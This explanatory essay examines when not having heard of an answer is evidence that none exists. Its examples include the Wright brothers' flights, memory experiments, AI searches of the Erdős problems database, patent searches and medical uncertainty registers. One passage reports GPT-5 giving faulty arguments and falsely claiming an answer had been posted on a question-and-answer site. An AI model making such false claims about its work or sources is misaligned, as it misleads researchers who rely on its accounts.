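Arguments from ignorance conclude that something is false because nobody has shown it to be true. Logicians have traditionally classed them as fallacies, though textbooks allow exceptions. Walton, in *Arguments from Ignorance*, treats them as a common and legitimate kind of argument with its own structure. Pedersen and Kallestrup criticize the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. They first suppose that a person's source covers a subject so well that, for nearly every statement *p* about it, such as "somebody has proved this conjecture", the source gives her evidence for *p* if and only if *p* is true.

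1. She has no evidence from the source that *p*.
2. If *p* were true, she would have such evidence. So *p* is false.
3. Then not-*p* is true, and not-*p* is also a statement about the subject. So she has evidence for not-*p*.

For a source this good, having no evidence for *p* amounts to having evidence against it. The steps are hard to fault, so any doubt must be about the supposition. Pedersen and Kallestrup say that the supposition may be hopeless in arithmetic, because Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided. The lack of a proof is therefore poor evidence that a conjecture is false. But not having heard of a proof can still be good evidence that nobody has found one.

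Hundleby (2021), in *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure*, connects Goldberg's work with Walton's. Walton thinks that the norms of a discussion determine when the participants may close it and let a conclusion stand. Hundleby regards coverage as an extreme case of this, because somebody who says "I would have heard" dismisses a surprising claim with almost no discussion. She also repeats Walton's warning that arguments of this kind create a presumption, and that it is a fallacy to treat the presumption as deductively proven. If someone tries and fails to show that anybody has the answer, we may go on assuming that nobody does, but the failure doesn't prove it.

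Some presumptions don't depend on coverage. *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* presents arguments from ignorance that are convincing even though the truth might well have stayed unknown. One example may be a prize committee's rule that a problem counts as unsolved until somebody submits a solution. The committee would be right to follow this rule even if it suspected that a solution existed, so the rule is little help in finding out whether the problem is really unsolved.

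### How much not hearing is worth

Let *p* now be the chance that somebody knows the answer, as estimated before considering whether one has heard anything, and let *h* be the chance that one would have heard if somebody did. Given that one has heard nothing, the chance that somebody knows is

p(1 − h) / (p(1 − h) + 1 − p).

To see where this comes from, imagine 1,000 questions, each with *p* = 0.2. Somebody knows the answer to about 200 of them, and nobody knows the answer to the other 800. With *h* = 0.95, one hears about 190 of the 200 and misses ten. That leaves 810 questions on which one has heard nothing, and somebody knows the answer to ten of those, or about 1 per cent. With *h* = 0.5, one misses 100 of the 200, and 100 out of 900 is about 11 per cent. (The formula assumes that nobody reports an answer that doesn't exist. Sources do make such mistakes: Pedersen and Kallestrup mention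 that *Der Spiegel* put an obituary of the elder George Bush online in 2012, while he was alive.)

| Chance beforehand that somebody knows | After hearing nothing, h = 0.5 | After hearing nothing, h = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 1% |
| 50% | 33% | 5% |
| 90% | 82% | 31% |

Someone who starts out thinking that an answer very probably exists should still be fairly suspicious that one does, even if they have excellent coverage and have heard nothing. If *h* is zero, hearing nothing doesn't change the original estimate.

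*h* is easy to overestimate, because news of an answer reaches you only if several things all happen. Suppose that your sources would learn of an answer nine times out of ten, that they would report nine out of ten of the answers they learned of, and that nine out of ten of those reports would reach you. Then *h* is only 0.73, and with *p* = 0.2 the chance that somebody knows is still about 6 per cent. More sources help if they are independent. Two independent sources with an *h* of 0.5 each give a combined *h* of 0.75, whereas ten newspapers that copy the same agency raise *h* little more than the agency alone would.

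You can roughly estimate *h* by listing twenty comparable results from the last few years and counting how many you had heard of before making the list. Librarians have more careful ways to measure what a search misses. The list includes only published results, so you can't use it to estimate how often people keep an answer to themselves.

### Experiments on inference from lack of knowledge

People use the same inference on their own memories. Gentner and Collins (1981), in *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge*, describe a man who was sure that he and Richard Nixon had never shaken hands, because it is "not something that one would forget". In 1975, Collins and other colleagues had described how a person finds nothing in memory about a claim, reasons that she would remember it if it were true, and concludes that it is false. They added that people expect to remember true things more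 than untrue ones. News is similar, since no newspaper reports each day that a conjecture is still unproved. For most questions, hearing nothing is the main evidence that they are still open.

Gentner and Collins tested two factors that should strengthen the inference, namely how memorable the event is and how much the person knows about the subject. Fourteen undergraduates rated the likelihood of events in short scenarios from −5 (certainly not) to +5 (certainly). In one scenario, somebody has seen an oriole and a starling, and the student rates how likely she is to have also seen a robin. In another version, the person is the student's niece, who does not remember ever seeing a robin. She either is five years old and knows very little about birds or knows a lot about them. Other versions replace the robin with a wren, which is easier to forget.

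Across ten such scenarios, the average rating fell from 1.26 to −0.78 when the students learned that the person remembered no such event. This second rating was close to neutral, at −0.10, if she was a novice, but −1.46 if she was an expert. For memorable events like seeing a robin, the average fell from 2.39 to −0.97, and for less memorable ones it fell from 0.12 to −0.59. The difference between the two final ratings could be due to chance, but the larger fall for memorable events was statistically significant.

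The formula produces the same pattern if *h* is the chance of remembering. Suppose *p* is 0.9 and *h* is 0.99 for the robin, and both are 0.5 for the wren. If the niece remembers neither bird, the chance that she has seen a robin is 8 per cent and the chance that she has seen a wren is 33 per cent, although the robin's chance was much higher at first.

In a second experiment, 14 other students drew a weaker inference from a person's lack of memory of an event when she recalled more similar items. Learning that she had no memory of the event lowered the average rating by 1.32 points when she recalled two other items, but by only 0.63 when she recalled five. Gentner and Collins had predicted the opposite. They thought people might judge someone's expertise by how many similar things she can recall, so somebody who remembers five animals from the zoo, but no elephant, would seem less likely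 to have seen an elephant than somebody who remembers only two. They suggest that the longer list drew attention to the items themselves and away from what the person knew.

The samples were small, both came from one college, and the students were rating imaginary people's memories instead of their own. The results suggest that people adjust the inference in roughly the right direction, but they can't show how often the inference is correct. Gentner and Collins cite a study by Brewer and Treyens in which subjects tried to remember the contents of a room. The subjects were most confident when rejecting striking objects that had not been there, and they did remember striking objects best. This is easier than judging whether you would have heard of a proof or an invention, because that also depends on what reporters and editors would do.

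### Scientific American and the Wright brothers

Early in 1906 the editors of *Scientific American* got this judgement badly wrong. A Parisian motoring paper had printed a letter in which Wilbur and Orville Wright described six flights from the previous autumn. The longest, on 5 October 1905, covered 38.956 kilometres, or about 24 miles. Van Hare (2016), in *The Wright Aeroplane and its Fabled Performance*, reproduces the list of flights, though he dates the magazine's reply a year too early.

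The editors responded on 13 January with *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Fabled Performances* (1906). They pointed out that the brothers had supposedly made these flights at Dayton, Ohio, a fairly large town, and that almost everybody was interested in flying machines. The American reporter, they wrote, "comes down the chimney when the door is locked in his face", and they found it hard to believe that such a reporter would not have found out about the flights and published the story long ago. They were also doubtful because Samuel Langley, the best-known American experimenter, had never successfully launched a machine with a man aboard. And the Wrights were reportedly offering their invention to France for a million francs, when the editors thought they would surely have gone to their own government first. The editors asked for "more light on the subject" without saying outright that the flights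 were invented.

The Wrights' flights were real, although the argument against them looks strong by Goldberg's conditions. Dayton had newspapers, the subject was sensational, and the brothers had been flying there for two seasons. The brothers had in fact approached the US War Department, which sent them form letters.

*They Wouldn't Believe The Wrights Had Flown*, by the brothers' authorised biographer Fred Kelly, who interviewed several of the editors involved, explains why the papers printed so little. In the spring of 1904 the Wrights invited the Dayton and Cincinnati papers to a cow pasture eight miles from Dayton, and about a dozen reporters came. The engine misfired, there was little wind, and the machine rose five or six feet and came down after about sixty feet. One or two reporters returned the next day, when the engine was still faulty, but none came after that, though the brothers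 were flying in circles by September.

Many other people saw them. Passengers on the electric railway beside the field went to the *Dayton Daily News* to ask why it had printed nothing, so often that they became a nuisance. "We just didn't believe it," the city editor, Dan Kumler, told Kelly. Luther Beard, managing editor of the *Dayton Journal*, often rode home with the brothers and felt sorry for them. He once asked Orville whether they had really stayed up for five minutes. Orville said they often did, and Beard decided from Orville's casual manner that there was no story. Another *Journal* editor, Frank Tunison, who also represented the Associated Press, had turned down the story of the first flight in 1903 and was annoyed to see even short items about the Wrights in his own paper.

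The *Scientific American* editors were probably right that reporters would hear about the flights, but they overlooked that a reporter also has to believe what he hears. Newspaper editors had read eminent scientists' explanations of why human flight was impossible. So *h* may have been nearer 0.2, although it seemed to be about 0.95. If the magazine's editors had started by giving the Wrights a one in ten chance of having flown, the lack of press reports should have reduced it only to about 8 per cent, not to 0.5 per cent.

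They also counted one doubt twice. They found the story improbable because they believed nobody could fly, then treated the lack of newspaper reports as separate confirmation, even though the same belief had kept the story out of the papers. According to Kelly, passengers on passing trains made a similar mistake. They saw what looked like a flying machine but reasoned that it couldn't be one, because the newspapers would have reported it. The papers also weren't independent of one another, since news from Dayton would often have reached papers elsewhere through the Associated Press, and so through Tunison.

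The editors also had evidence besides silence. The letter gave dates, distances and the reason each flight ended. A. I. Root, an Ohio dealer in beekeeping supplies, had watched the first full circle in September 1904 and sent *Scientific American* an eyewitness account, free to use. Kelly writes that the editor did not try to look into it. In June 1904 the magazine had even printed a short item, since reprinted, about a Wright machine that left the ground and soon dropped. When a direct report like Root's exists, the most useful thing to do is check it.

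Checking the Wrights' claims took little effort. In December 1905 Henry Weaver, an Ohio businessman, went to Dayton because his brother-in-law in Paris wanted to know whether the Wrights were telling the truth. He questioned a banker's family and the neighbouring farmers, and was convinced before he left town. A few months later, after the Wrights had given the Aero Club of America the names of 17 witnesses, the *Scientific American* editors sent each witness eleven questions. They received eleven replies and accepted the flights in *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Performances* (1906). By December they had published an editorial headed *Genesis of the First Successful Aeroplane* (1906).

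In their April article the editors blamed the Wright brothers' refusal to disclose their unpatented machine. Kelly dismisses this as an excuse, since the Wrights flew in an open field next to a road and two railways. But he also says they asked visitors not to take photographs, and at first tried to stay on the ground when a railway car was passing.

### Bubbles that shut information out

Root had been writing about the Wrights since March 1904 in his own magazine, *Gleanings in Bee Culture*, so for a while some American beekeepers knew more about aviation than readers of *Scientific American* did. *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (Nguyen, 2020) distinguishes two ways a group can miss such information. In an epistemic bubble, relevant voices are absent, perhaps by accident. In an echo chamber, members have learned to distrust all outside voices. People who didn't read beekeeping magazines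 were in a bubble about the Wrights. Kumler was closer to being in an echo chamber, because witnesses came to his office and he discounted what they told him.

Both reduce *h*, but a person in a bubble finds this especially hard to notice. Her sources seem complete because she doesn't know what they leave out. She may use "I would have heard" to dismiss the first outsider who brings the missing news, and lose her best chance of finding out how poor her coverage is. Specialists can be in this position too. The Raynaud's researchers of the early 1980s knew their own journals thoroughly, but those journals did not discuss fish oil.

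According to Nguyen, mere exposure to evidence can burst a bubble but may make an echo chamber stronger. So it helps somebody in a bubble to ask a few people in neighbouring fields whether they have heard of an answer. Somebody in an echo chamber should first ask how many reports she has already received and thrown away. Goldberg's fourth condition requires that no report has arrived, and Kumler, who had received dozens, could not honestly have claimed to meet it.

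### The argument from billions of people

Even perfect coverage can't rule out a person who has found the answer and told nobody. Yudkowsky's point about six billion people is strongest here, because nobody can question them all, but only those able to find the answer affect the chance that someone privately has it. For the 300 people imagined earlier, that chance was about 3 per cent. For 2,000 people, each again with an independent one in 10,000 chance of privately having the answer, it is 1 − 0.9999^2000, or about 18 per cent. Hearing nothing does not lower this figure, because the figure covers only people who would not have told anyone.

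How much the rest of humanity adds to the 18 per cent depends on each outsider's chance of having the answer. If that chance is one in a trillion, the world's eight billion people raise the total to about 19 per cent. If it is one in a billion, we should expect about eight of them to have solved the problem secretly, so somebody almost certainly has the answer. Nobody can measure chances that small directly. But if a typical hard problem had eight unknown solvers among the general public, some would surely publish, and amateurs would often settle famous questions. They rarely do, which favours the smaller figure for problems that take years of training. The larger figure is less implausible for a puzzle that anyone can understand and solve with one lucky idea.

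The calculation also assumes that the 2,000 people's chances are independent, which they seldom are. Suppose they work in 20 laboratories of 100 people and colleagues share everything. Each person still has a one in 10,000 chance of having the answer, but there are only 20 separate chances, so the chance that anyone has the answer falls from 18 per cent to 0.2 per cent. If people instead divide up the possible approaches so that only one person can succeed, the individual chances add up to 20 per cent, which is the most that 2,000 chances of one in 10,000 can give, however the people are connected.

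A discovery that many people share can sharply raise the chance that somebody has the answer. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a new method has begun to circulate, that the method gives each of the 2,000 people a one in 1,000 chance of having the answer, and that nobody has any chance without it. Each person's chance is still one in 10,000 on average, and the chance that somebody has the answer is about 9 per cent, half what it would be if their chances were independent. But for anyone who learns that the method is out, that chance rises to 86 per cent. OpenAI's announcement of October 2026 had this kind of effect on the Riemann Hypothesis, since every number theorist who read it had a better chance of finding a proof than the day before. An estimate based on the previous 160 years would have been far too low for the next six weeks.

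## Searching the published record and estimating what was missed

Anyone who doubts that they would have heard of an answer can search for one. A search can cover old papers and obscure journals that no newspaper would report on. If it finds nothing, the searcher still has to judge how likely the search was to find an answer if one existed. Mathematicians got unusually good evidence on this in 2025 and 2026, when several teams used AI systems to go through the same long list of problems listed as unsolved and found that people had solved some of them decades earlier.

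### What "open" meant in the Erdős database

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed problems throughout his letters and his more than 1,500 papers. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website, Erdős Problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, he had found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved and which they had forgotten. By the end of October 2025 the site listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them as open.

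Strictly, the label "open" records what Bloom believes. A disclaimer under each open problem says that its status "reflects the current belief of the owner of this website" and advises readers to do their own search before putting serious work into it. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025) take the label to mean, in practice, that at least one professional mathematician has looked online for a published solution and failed to find one. Mehtaab Sawhney, a coauthor, spent time on problem 490 as a graduate student and recommended it to other students as a beautiful problem. He later found a paper that had already solved it, under the unhelpful title "On a problem of P. Erdős".

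In October 2025 Sawhney and Mark Sellke gave OpenAI's GPT-5 every problem the site listed as open and told it to search for a solution anyway. It found published solutions to ten of them, though one solved only part of the problem, and notable partial results on ten more. A post from OpenAI, since deleted, gave the impression that GPT-5 had solved the problems itself. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" (eWeek, *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*) and explained that GPT-5 had found references he didn't know about.

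He had missed them for understandable reasons. Problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper that poses many other problems and has about 700 citations, so following the citations would have meant a great deal of reading. The paper that settles problem 515 proves a more general theorem in different vocabulary, without mentioning Erdős or his problem. Christian Pommerenke answered problem 1043 in 1961, in a brief comment between two theorems, after doing most of the work in an earlier paper in German. Even the reviewer who summarised the 1961 paper for mathematicians' main reviewing database overlooked the comment. For problem 750, GPT-5 found a partial result about a slightly different question and supplied the missing step. A keyword search could not have supplied that step, and Swanson had to do something similar by hand for fish oil.

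Specialists can miss a paper on a question they care about. Bubeck and colleagues include an account by Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, who had wondered for years about the minimum number of parity checks, or defining constraints, that a certain kind of error-correcting code needs. GPT-5 first gave them faulty arguments and falsely claimed that one of them had already received the answer on a question-and-answer site. It then produced a correct proof of half the result, and they worked out the other half. They later learned that Noga Alon had published the whole answer nearly three years before, with the same proof of the first half. Their first request to GPT-5 was for a solution and did not ask for a search. When somebody later asked GPT-5 Pro for any information about the question, it named Alon's paper.

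### Google DeepMind's study of 700 open problems

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach. From 2 to 9 December 2025, a team led by Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on the model Gemini Deep Think, on all 700 problems then marked open. Aletheia attempted each problem and checked its own answer, and mathematicians graded the answers that passed.

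| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems marked open | 700 |
| Answers that passed Aletheia's own check | 212 |
| Answers that the mathematicians could grade | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct for the question Erdős intended | 13 |
| Of these 13, already in the literature | 9 |
| Of these 13, apparently new | 4 |

Of the 63 answers, 50 were correct solutions to the wrong question, which left 13. Most often, Aletheia had read a technical term in a valid sense that Erdős did not intend. In other cases, the website or Erdős himself had left something out of the problem statement, which made the problem too easy. Ambiguities and omissions like these make it hard to check a claim that nobody knows the answer to a question.

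The last two numbers changed several times. At one stage the team counted nine new solutions. In January 2026 they announced five, with eight already in the literature, and on 5 February they revised those counts to four and nine. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, still gives the January figures. The team says the number of new solutions fell each time because they found earlier solutions in the literature, not because of mathematical errors.

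The February change concerned problem 935. Wouter van Doorn, an amateur mathematician who works in customer service, noticed that the part Aletheia had solved was almost identical to part of problem 367. He had posted the same construction on the page for problem 367 on 20 November, less than two weeks before Aletheia's run began. The answer was already on Bloom's website under a different problem number, and a team of professional mathematicians had not seen it.

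Feng and colleagues write that the longest and most arduous step was finding out whether the solutions were already in the literature and whether they addressed the intended problem. It makes sense that this was harder than checking the proofs, because a referee can finish reading a proof, but there is always another journal to search. Lean doesn't help with the search, since it can certify that a proof is correct but not that it is new.

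Some of the earlier answers were in places where hardly anyone would look. Problem 1089 asks how many points are needed in a high-dimensional space to guarantee a given number of different distances between them. Two mathematicians named Bannai had settled it in a remark in a 1981 paper, seemingly without knowing that Erdős had asked. Problem 397 was nearly identical to a question from the 2012 selection test for China's mathematical olympiad team, which a forum user had called "too easy". Mathematicians outside the DeepMind study found that Marshall Hall had given a counterexample to problem 707 in passing in 1947, decades before Erdős posed it.

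Even Erdős's own papers can be overlooked. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced that he and a friend had used an AI model to solve problem 333, which they believed was unsolved. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved it in a 1977 paper. Barreto asked everybody on the site to search the literature more carefully and said he had now made the same mistake twice.

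### Why nine in 700 is a lower bound

The study found nine wrong labels in 700, about 1.3 per cent, but it was not designed to measure the accuracy of Bloom's list and could have missed others. Aletheia offered a possibly correct answer to only 212 problems. The mathematicians learned nothing about the literature on the other 488, and little from the 137 answers that were wrong. A problem whose solution is in an old journal counts towards the nine only if Aletheia found the paper or solved the problem itself, and the graders then recognised what it had done.

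The count of nine could also rise, because the four "new" solutions may not be new. Feng and colleagues describe their classification as an upper bound on novelty, and think it plausible that people had already found all of the solutions and never bothered to publish them. The count could fall to seven or eight under a stricter standard, which would exclude van Doorn's comment, which was a few weeks old, and perhaps a 2014 blog post on problem 659 that left one case unaddressed.

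Of the 13 problems that Aletheia answered properly, nine (69 per cent) already had answers in the literature. That figure can't be applied to the whole list either, because an AI agent is more likely to solve easy problems, which are also the ones that somebody is most likely to have solved in passing. The true share of wrong labels in December 2025 was therefore between about 1 per cent and 69 per cent, and probably much nearer 1 per cent.

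*OpenFrontiers* (2026), another collection of unsolved problems, had the same trouble as Bloom's list. During its compilation, it had to drop a question from the Kourovka Notebook, a long-running list of problems in group theory, because the answer was already in print.

Wrongly labelling a problem as open can also keep people from discovering the mistake. Barreto and his friend noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress on a problem if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they made the problem seem easier than it was. The label presumably affects human mathematicians too. Someone who reads that a problem is open may start on a proof straight away, as Sawhney did, without first searching the literature for one.

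### Failed searches as evidence

After GPT-5's success, Bloom, the mathematician Terence Tao and others began posting their failed searches on the site. Bubeck and colleagues call such a post a "soft certificate" that the published literature probably contains no solution. Without these posts, a reader who sees a problem marked "open" cannot tell how many people have searched for a solution or for how long.

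A failed search is better evidence when the searcher has a good record. In January 2026 Barreto and his friend solved problem 728 with GPT-5.2 Pro. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) mentions that a commenter called KoishiChan, who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved first, looked for one to this problem and found none. The paper says only that nobody had found prior literature by the time of writing.

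Problem 281 suggests that this caution was wise. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem while a new database reveals* reported that Tao called an AI solution to it "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of a machine solving an open problem. Shortly afterwards, KoishiChan found that the answer followed from a theorem of Rogers and a result Davenport and Erdős published in 1936. The AI's proof was different, but the problem had not really been open. Rogers's theorem was apparently not available online, and Erdős seems not to have known of it when he posed the problem in 1980.

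### Obscure problems and famous ones

Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems Aletheia resolved had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. They add that, in their experience, mathematicians very rarely publish results that others have already published. The solutions were so simple that they would have attracted no attention if a person had found them, so nobody recorded them as solutions to anything.

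A solution to a famous problem is less likely to be missed, because whoever finds it knows its importance. Erdős asked in 1946 how often the same distance can occur among a given number of points in the plane. Mathematicians wrote many papers on this "unit distance" problem, and anyone who settled it would have announced it, as OpenAI did in May 2026. A forgotten proof is still conceivable, but its author and every referee and reader would have had to overlook its importance. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of the Erdős problems AI solved were forgotten until the website revived them and needed only slight changes to well-known techniques, but that three of them, including the unit distance problem, were famous in their fields.

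Bloom chose the 68 entries in that benchmark in August 2026, from 652 open problems, as the hardest and most interesting ones left. Most had received a great deal of attention for decades. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) states that no proof of any of the 68 was known in August, and that people and AI systems had solved 17 of them by 29 October. So the main danger with a famous problem is that it has been solved since somebody last checked, while an obscure one may already have been solved when it was first listed as open.

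How much searching is needed depends on how many people have worked on the problem. If a problem has its own conferences and survey articles, a recent survey by a specialist is usually enough to show that nobody had published an answer when the survey appeared. If only three people have written about a problem, their failure to mention an answer is weak evidence that none has been published, and the search has to cover neighbouring fields, other languages and more general theorems that would settle the problem as a special case.

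### Estimating what two searches missed

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by a method called capture-recapture. Suppose a biologist nets 40 fish, marks them and puts them back. Later she nets 30 fish and finds marks on 24 of them. Since 24 is 80 per cent of 30, she infers that her first catch was about 80 per cent of the fish in the lake, so the lake holds about 50.

The same calculation works for literature searches. Suppose that one librarian finds 40 papers relevant to a question and another, working independently, finds 30, and that 24 papers are on both lists. The estimated number of relevant papers is

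40 × 30 / 24 = 50.

Together the librarians found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different papers, so their joint recall, the share of the relevant papers they found between them, is about 46/50, or 92 per cent. The individual rates give the same result. The first librarian found 80 per cent of the second's papers and the second found 60 per cent of the first's, so the chance that both miss a given paper is 0.2 × 0.4, or 8 per cent.

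If the overlap had been only two papers, the estimate would have been 600, and the librarians would have found 68 of them, or about 11 per cent. With no overlap, the method gives no estimate, but the librarians would have good reason to suspect they had missed many papers. Chance also affects the estimate when the numbers are this small. In the example with 24 shared papers, a standard approximation gives a 95 per cent range that extends to about 55 papers, so joint recall could be as low as 84 per cent.

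Joint recall can be used as *h*, the chance of having heard, in the formula for hearing nothing. Suppose the chance that somebody had published the answer was 20 per cent before the search, and neither librarian found it. With *h* at 0.92, the chance that a published answer exists falls to about 2 per cent. This estimate covers only published answers, and it assumes that a paper with the answer would be as easy to find as the other relevant papers. That assumption fails for a remark like the Bannais' in 1981. A librarian could have found every paper on distances between points, including theirs, and still not noticed that one of them settled problem 1089.

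The calculation also depends on the two searches being independent, and they rarely are. Suppose there are 80 relevant papers, but 30 of them are in languages that neither librarian reads or in journals that are not online. The librarians search the other 50 as before, find the same 46 papers with the same overlap, and again estimate a total of 50. They believe they have found 92 per cent of the papers, but they have found only 57.5 per cent. The chance that a published answer exists is then about 10 per cent instead of 2 per cent. The librarians cannot detect the mistake from their lists, because papers that neither of them could have found do not affect the overlap.

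A milder version of this happens when some papers are easier to find than others. Both librarians find the well-cited papers and miss the neglected ones, so their lists overlap heavily and the estimated total is too small. The estimate can also be much too large. If one librarian searches mostly in English and the other mostly in German, they will share few papers even if together they have found nearly everything.

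AI models that search the web are likely to miss the same results. If Rogers's theorem was not online, ten models would have been as likely to miss it as one, and their ten soft certificates would have provided little more evidence than the first. A second search is more informative if it uses a different method. If the first used keywords, the second could follow citations backwards from recent papers, or a searcher could ask an elderly specialist what people worked on in the 1960s.

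You can also test recall directly by taking 50 old problems whose published solutions you know, giving the searcher only the problem statements, and counting how many of the solutions the searcher finds. The result will probably be too high, because the solutions you know of are ones that somebody was able to find.

Capture-recapture can't be applied to the two AI searches of Bloom's list, because the ten problems GPT-5 found solutions to were no longer listed as open when Aletheia searched. Fisheries biologists have a related method for catches that they do not put back. If each catch takes the same share of the remaining fish, the second will be smaller than the first by that share. GPT-5 found ten solutions and Aletheia's run led to nine, a drop of a tenth, which suggests that each search found about a tenth of the remaining problems wrongly listed as open, and that there were about 100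 to start with. But the estimate would fall to 50 if Aletheia's run had led to eight, and to 33 if it had led to seven. The two searches also worked in different ways, and the list grew between them, so the total deserves little weight. Still, the comparison suggests that GPT-5's search in October missed a good many published solutions.

### Patent offices

Patent examiners search for earlier disclosures to decide whether an invention is new, because an inventor can get a patent only if nobody had made the invention public before. In the United States the law entitles the applicant to a patent unless the office finds a reason to refuse, so a search that finds nothing counts in the applicant's favour.

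The search is short. Mark Lemley, a law professor, estimated in *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2001) that an American examiner spent about 18 hours in total on an application, including reading it and corresponding with the applicant. Because most patents never earn any money and very few end up in court, he thought it cheaper to check every application quickly and leave the thorough search to people with a reason to pay for it. A company facing a lawsuit over a patent can afford to send people through foreign libraries to find an old publication that invalidates the patent.

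Those thorough searches often succeed. In 1998 John Allison and Lemley published a study of about 300 American patents on whose validity the courts had given a final ruling, and the courts had found 46 per cent of them invalid. That rate can't be applied to all patents, because companies fight to a final ruling mainly when the outcome is in doubt, and patents that are obviously sound or obviously worthless seldom get that far. Courts also strike down patents for reasons unrelated to novelty, such as a poor description of the invention. Still, the figure shows that a patent issued after a trained searcher found nothing can have little better than an even chance of surviving once an opponent with money looks properly. Something similar happened with Bloom's list when AI companies took an interest in it.

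Patent law is also strict about what counts as public. In 1986 an American appeals court held that a single doctoral thesis, catalogued in the library of the University of Freiburg in Germany, was enough to defeat a later patent application, whether or not anybody had read it. Novelty in this sense depends on the record, so an invention described in a forgotten thesis is not new, even if no living person knows how to make it. Likewise, a problem is not unsolved if an old journal contains a proof. But if the author is dead and no one remembers the proof, "nobody knows the answer" might still be true until someone reads it again.

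### Registers of medical uncertainty

Doctors have a more demanding way to establish that nobody knows the answer to a question. In the 2000s Iain Chalmers and others in Britain set up the UK Database of Uncertainties about the Effects of Treatments (DUETs) to collect questions that research had not answered. Many came from patients and clinicians, and others from published reviews and guidelines. DUETs listed a question only if no reliable, up-to-date systematic review had addressed it, or if such a review had found that the uncertainty remained.

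In a systematic review, researchers write down beforehand what they are looking for, search several databases by a stated method, and combine the studies they find. A critic can see which databases they searched and when, and repeat the search. A review that leaves a question uncertain is therefore much stronger evidence that nobody knows the answer than Bloom's label, which does not show how anybody searched.

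The other ground for listing a question is weaker. If there is no review, the answer may already be in trials that nobody has combined. This happened with streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, as a treatment for heart attacks. In 1992 Joseph Lau and colleagues combined 33 trials in order of date. By 1973, after eight trials with 2,432 patients, the combined results already showed that the drug saved lives. Researchers enrolled 34,542 more patients in another 25 trials, which hardly changed the estimate. Under the DUETs rule, the question would have qualified for the list in 1973 because nobody had reviewed the trials. A reader who took the listing to mean that the evidence did not exist would have seen a need for a ninth trial instead of a review of the first eight.

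## Reasoning from what the field understands about the problem

A search covers only what people have written down. Nick, whose comment under *No One Knows What Science Doesn't Know* started the dispute about Friendly AI, relied instead on his knowledge of the field. For example, a physicist who knows that an answer requires a collision no machine can produce can be sure that nobody has found it, even in unpublished work. This reasoning works only if her field is right about what an answer requires, and in October 2026 computer scientists discovered that they had misjudged some of their best-studied problems.

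### Missing means

A reply to Nick gives the example of physics at the Planck energy, where quantum effects on gravity should become strong. The commenter allows that one of the string theories may be right. But nobody can know that it is, because nobody has access to particles with that much energy, and two theories that differ only there predict nearly the same results everywhere else. The Planck energy is about 1.2 × 10^19 gigaelectronvolts (GeV). The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, the most powerful accelerator ever built, collides protons at 13,600 GeV, which is too low by a factor of nearly 10^15.

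This reasoning fails when the evidence can be obtained another way. Some theories of quantum gravity predict that high-energy light travels at a slightly different speed from low-energy light. The difference is far too small to measure in a laboratory, but the delay would add up over a long journey. In 2009 astronomers using the Fermi space telescope reported a 31 GeV photon from a burst about seven billion light years away. The photon arrived within a second of the start of the burst, which ruled out the simplest version of the effect, in which the speed changes by the ratio of the photon's energy to the Planck energy. Physicists had therefore tested one prediction about the Planck scale without a machine that could reach it.

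Calculations can be out of reach in the same way. At the end of 2025 the record for π was 314 trillion decimal digits, set by the technology site StorageReview. Nobody knows the digit in decimal place 10^30. The fastest known methods calculate all the earlier digits too, and storing those would take millions of times more space than all the world's computers have. Other methods need little storage but far more time.

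A similar argument about binary digits would have failed. In 1995 Simon Plouffe, working with David Bailey and Peter Borwein, found a formula for calculating a binary digit of π without calculating the digits before it. In 2000 Colin Percival used it on volunteers' computers to find that the quadrillionth binary digit is 0. The longest full calculation at the time had reached 206 billion decimal places, equivalent to about 685 billion binary digits. Somebody who judged from that record would have concluded that the quadrillionth binary digit, more than a thousand times further along, could not yet be calculated.

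More computing power would not be enough to find the sixth busy beaver number, BB(6). A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a short table of rules. BB(*n*) is the largest number of steps that a machine with *n* internal states and two symbols can take before stopping, if it starts on a blank tape. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that BB(5) is 47,176,870. In 2025 one of its contributors showed that BB(6) is larger than a tower of powers, 2 to the 2 to the 2 and so on, whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos.

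No computer could count that many steps, so the contributors got the lower bound by working out mathematically what such machines do. They got stuck on machines like one they call Antihydra. It starts with 8 and keeps multiplying by one and a half, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. It stops only if the odd numbers in the list ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. If odd and even numbers come up about as often as heads and tails, it will almost certainly never stop, but in 2025 nobody could prove that, and nobody can know BB(6) without settling Antihydra. Mathematicians need a new idea for this, and one might appear next week, whereas an accelerator a thousand trillion times more powerful will not. A claim that nobody knows BB(6) therefore needs checking much more often than the claim about Planck energies.

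### Barrier results

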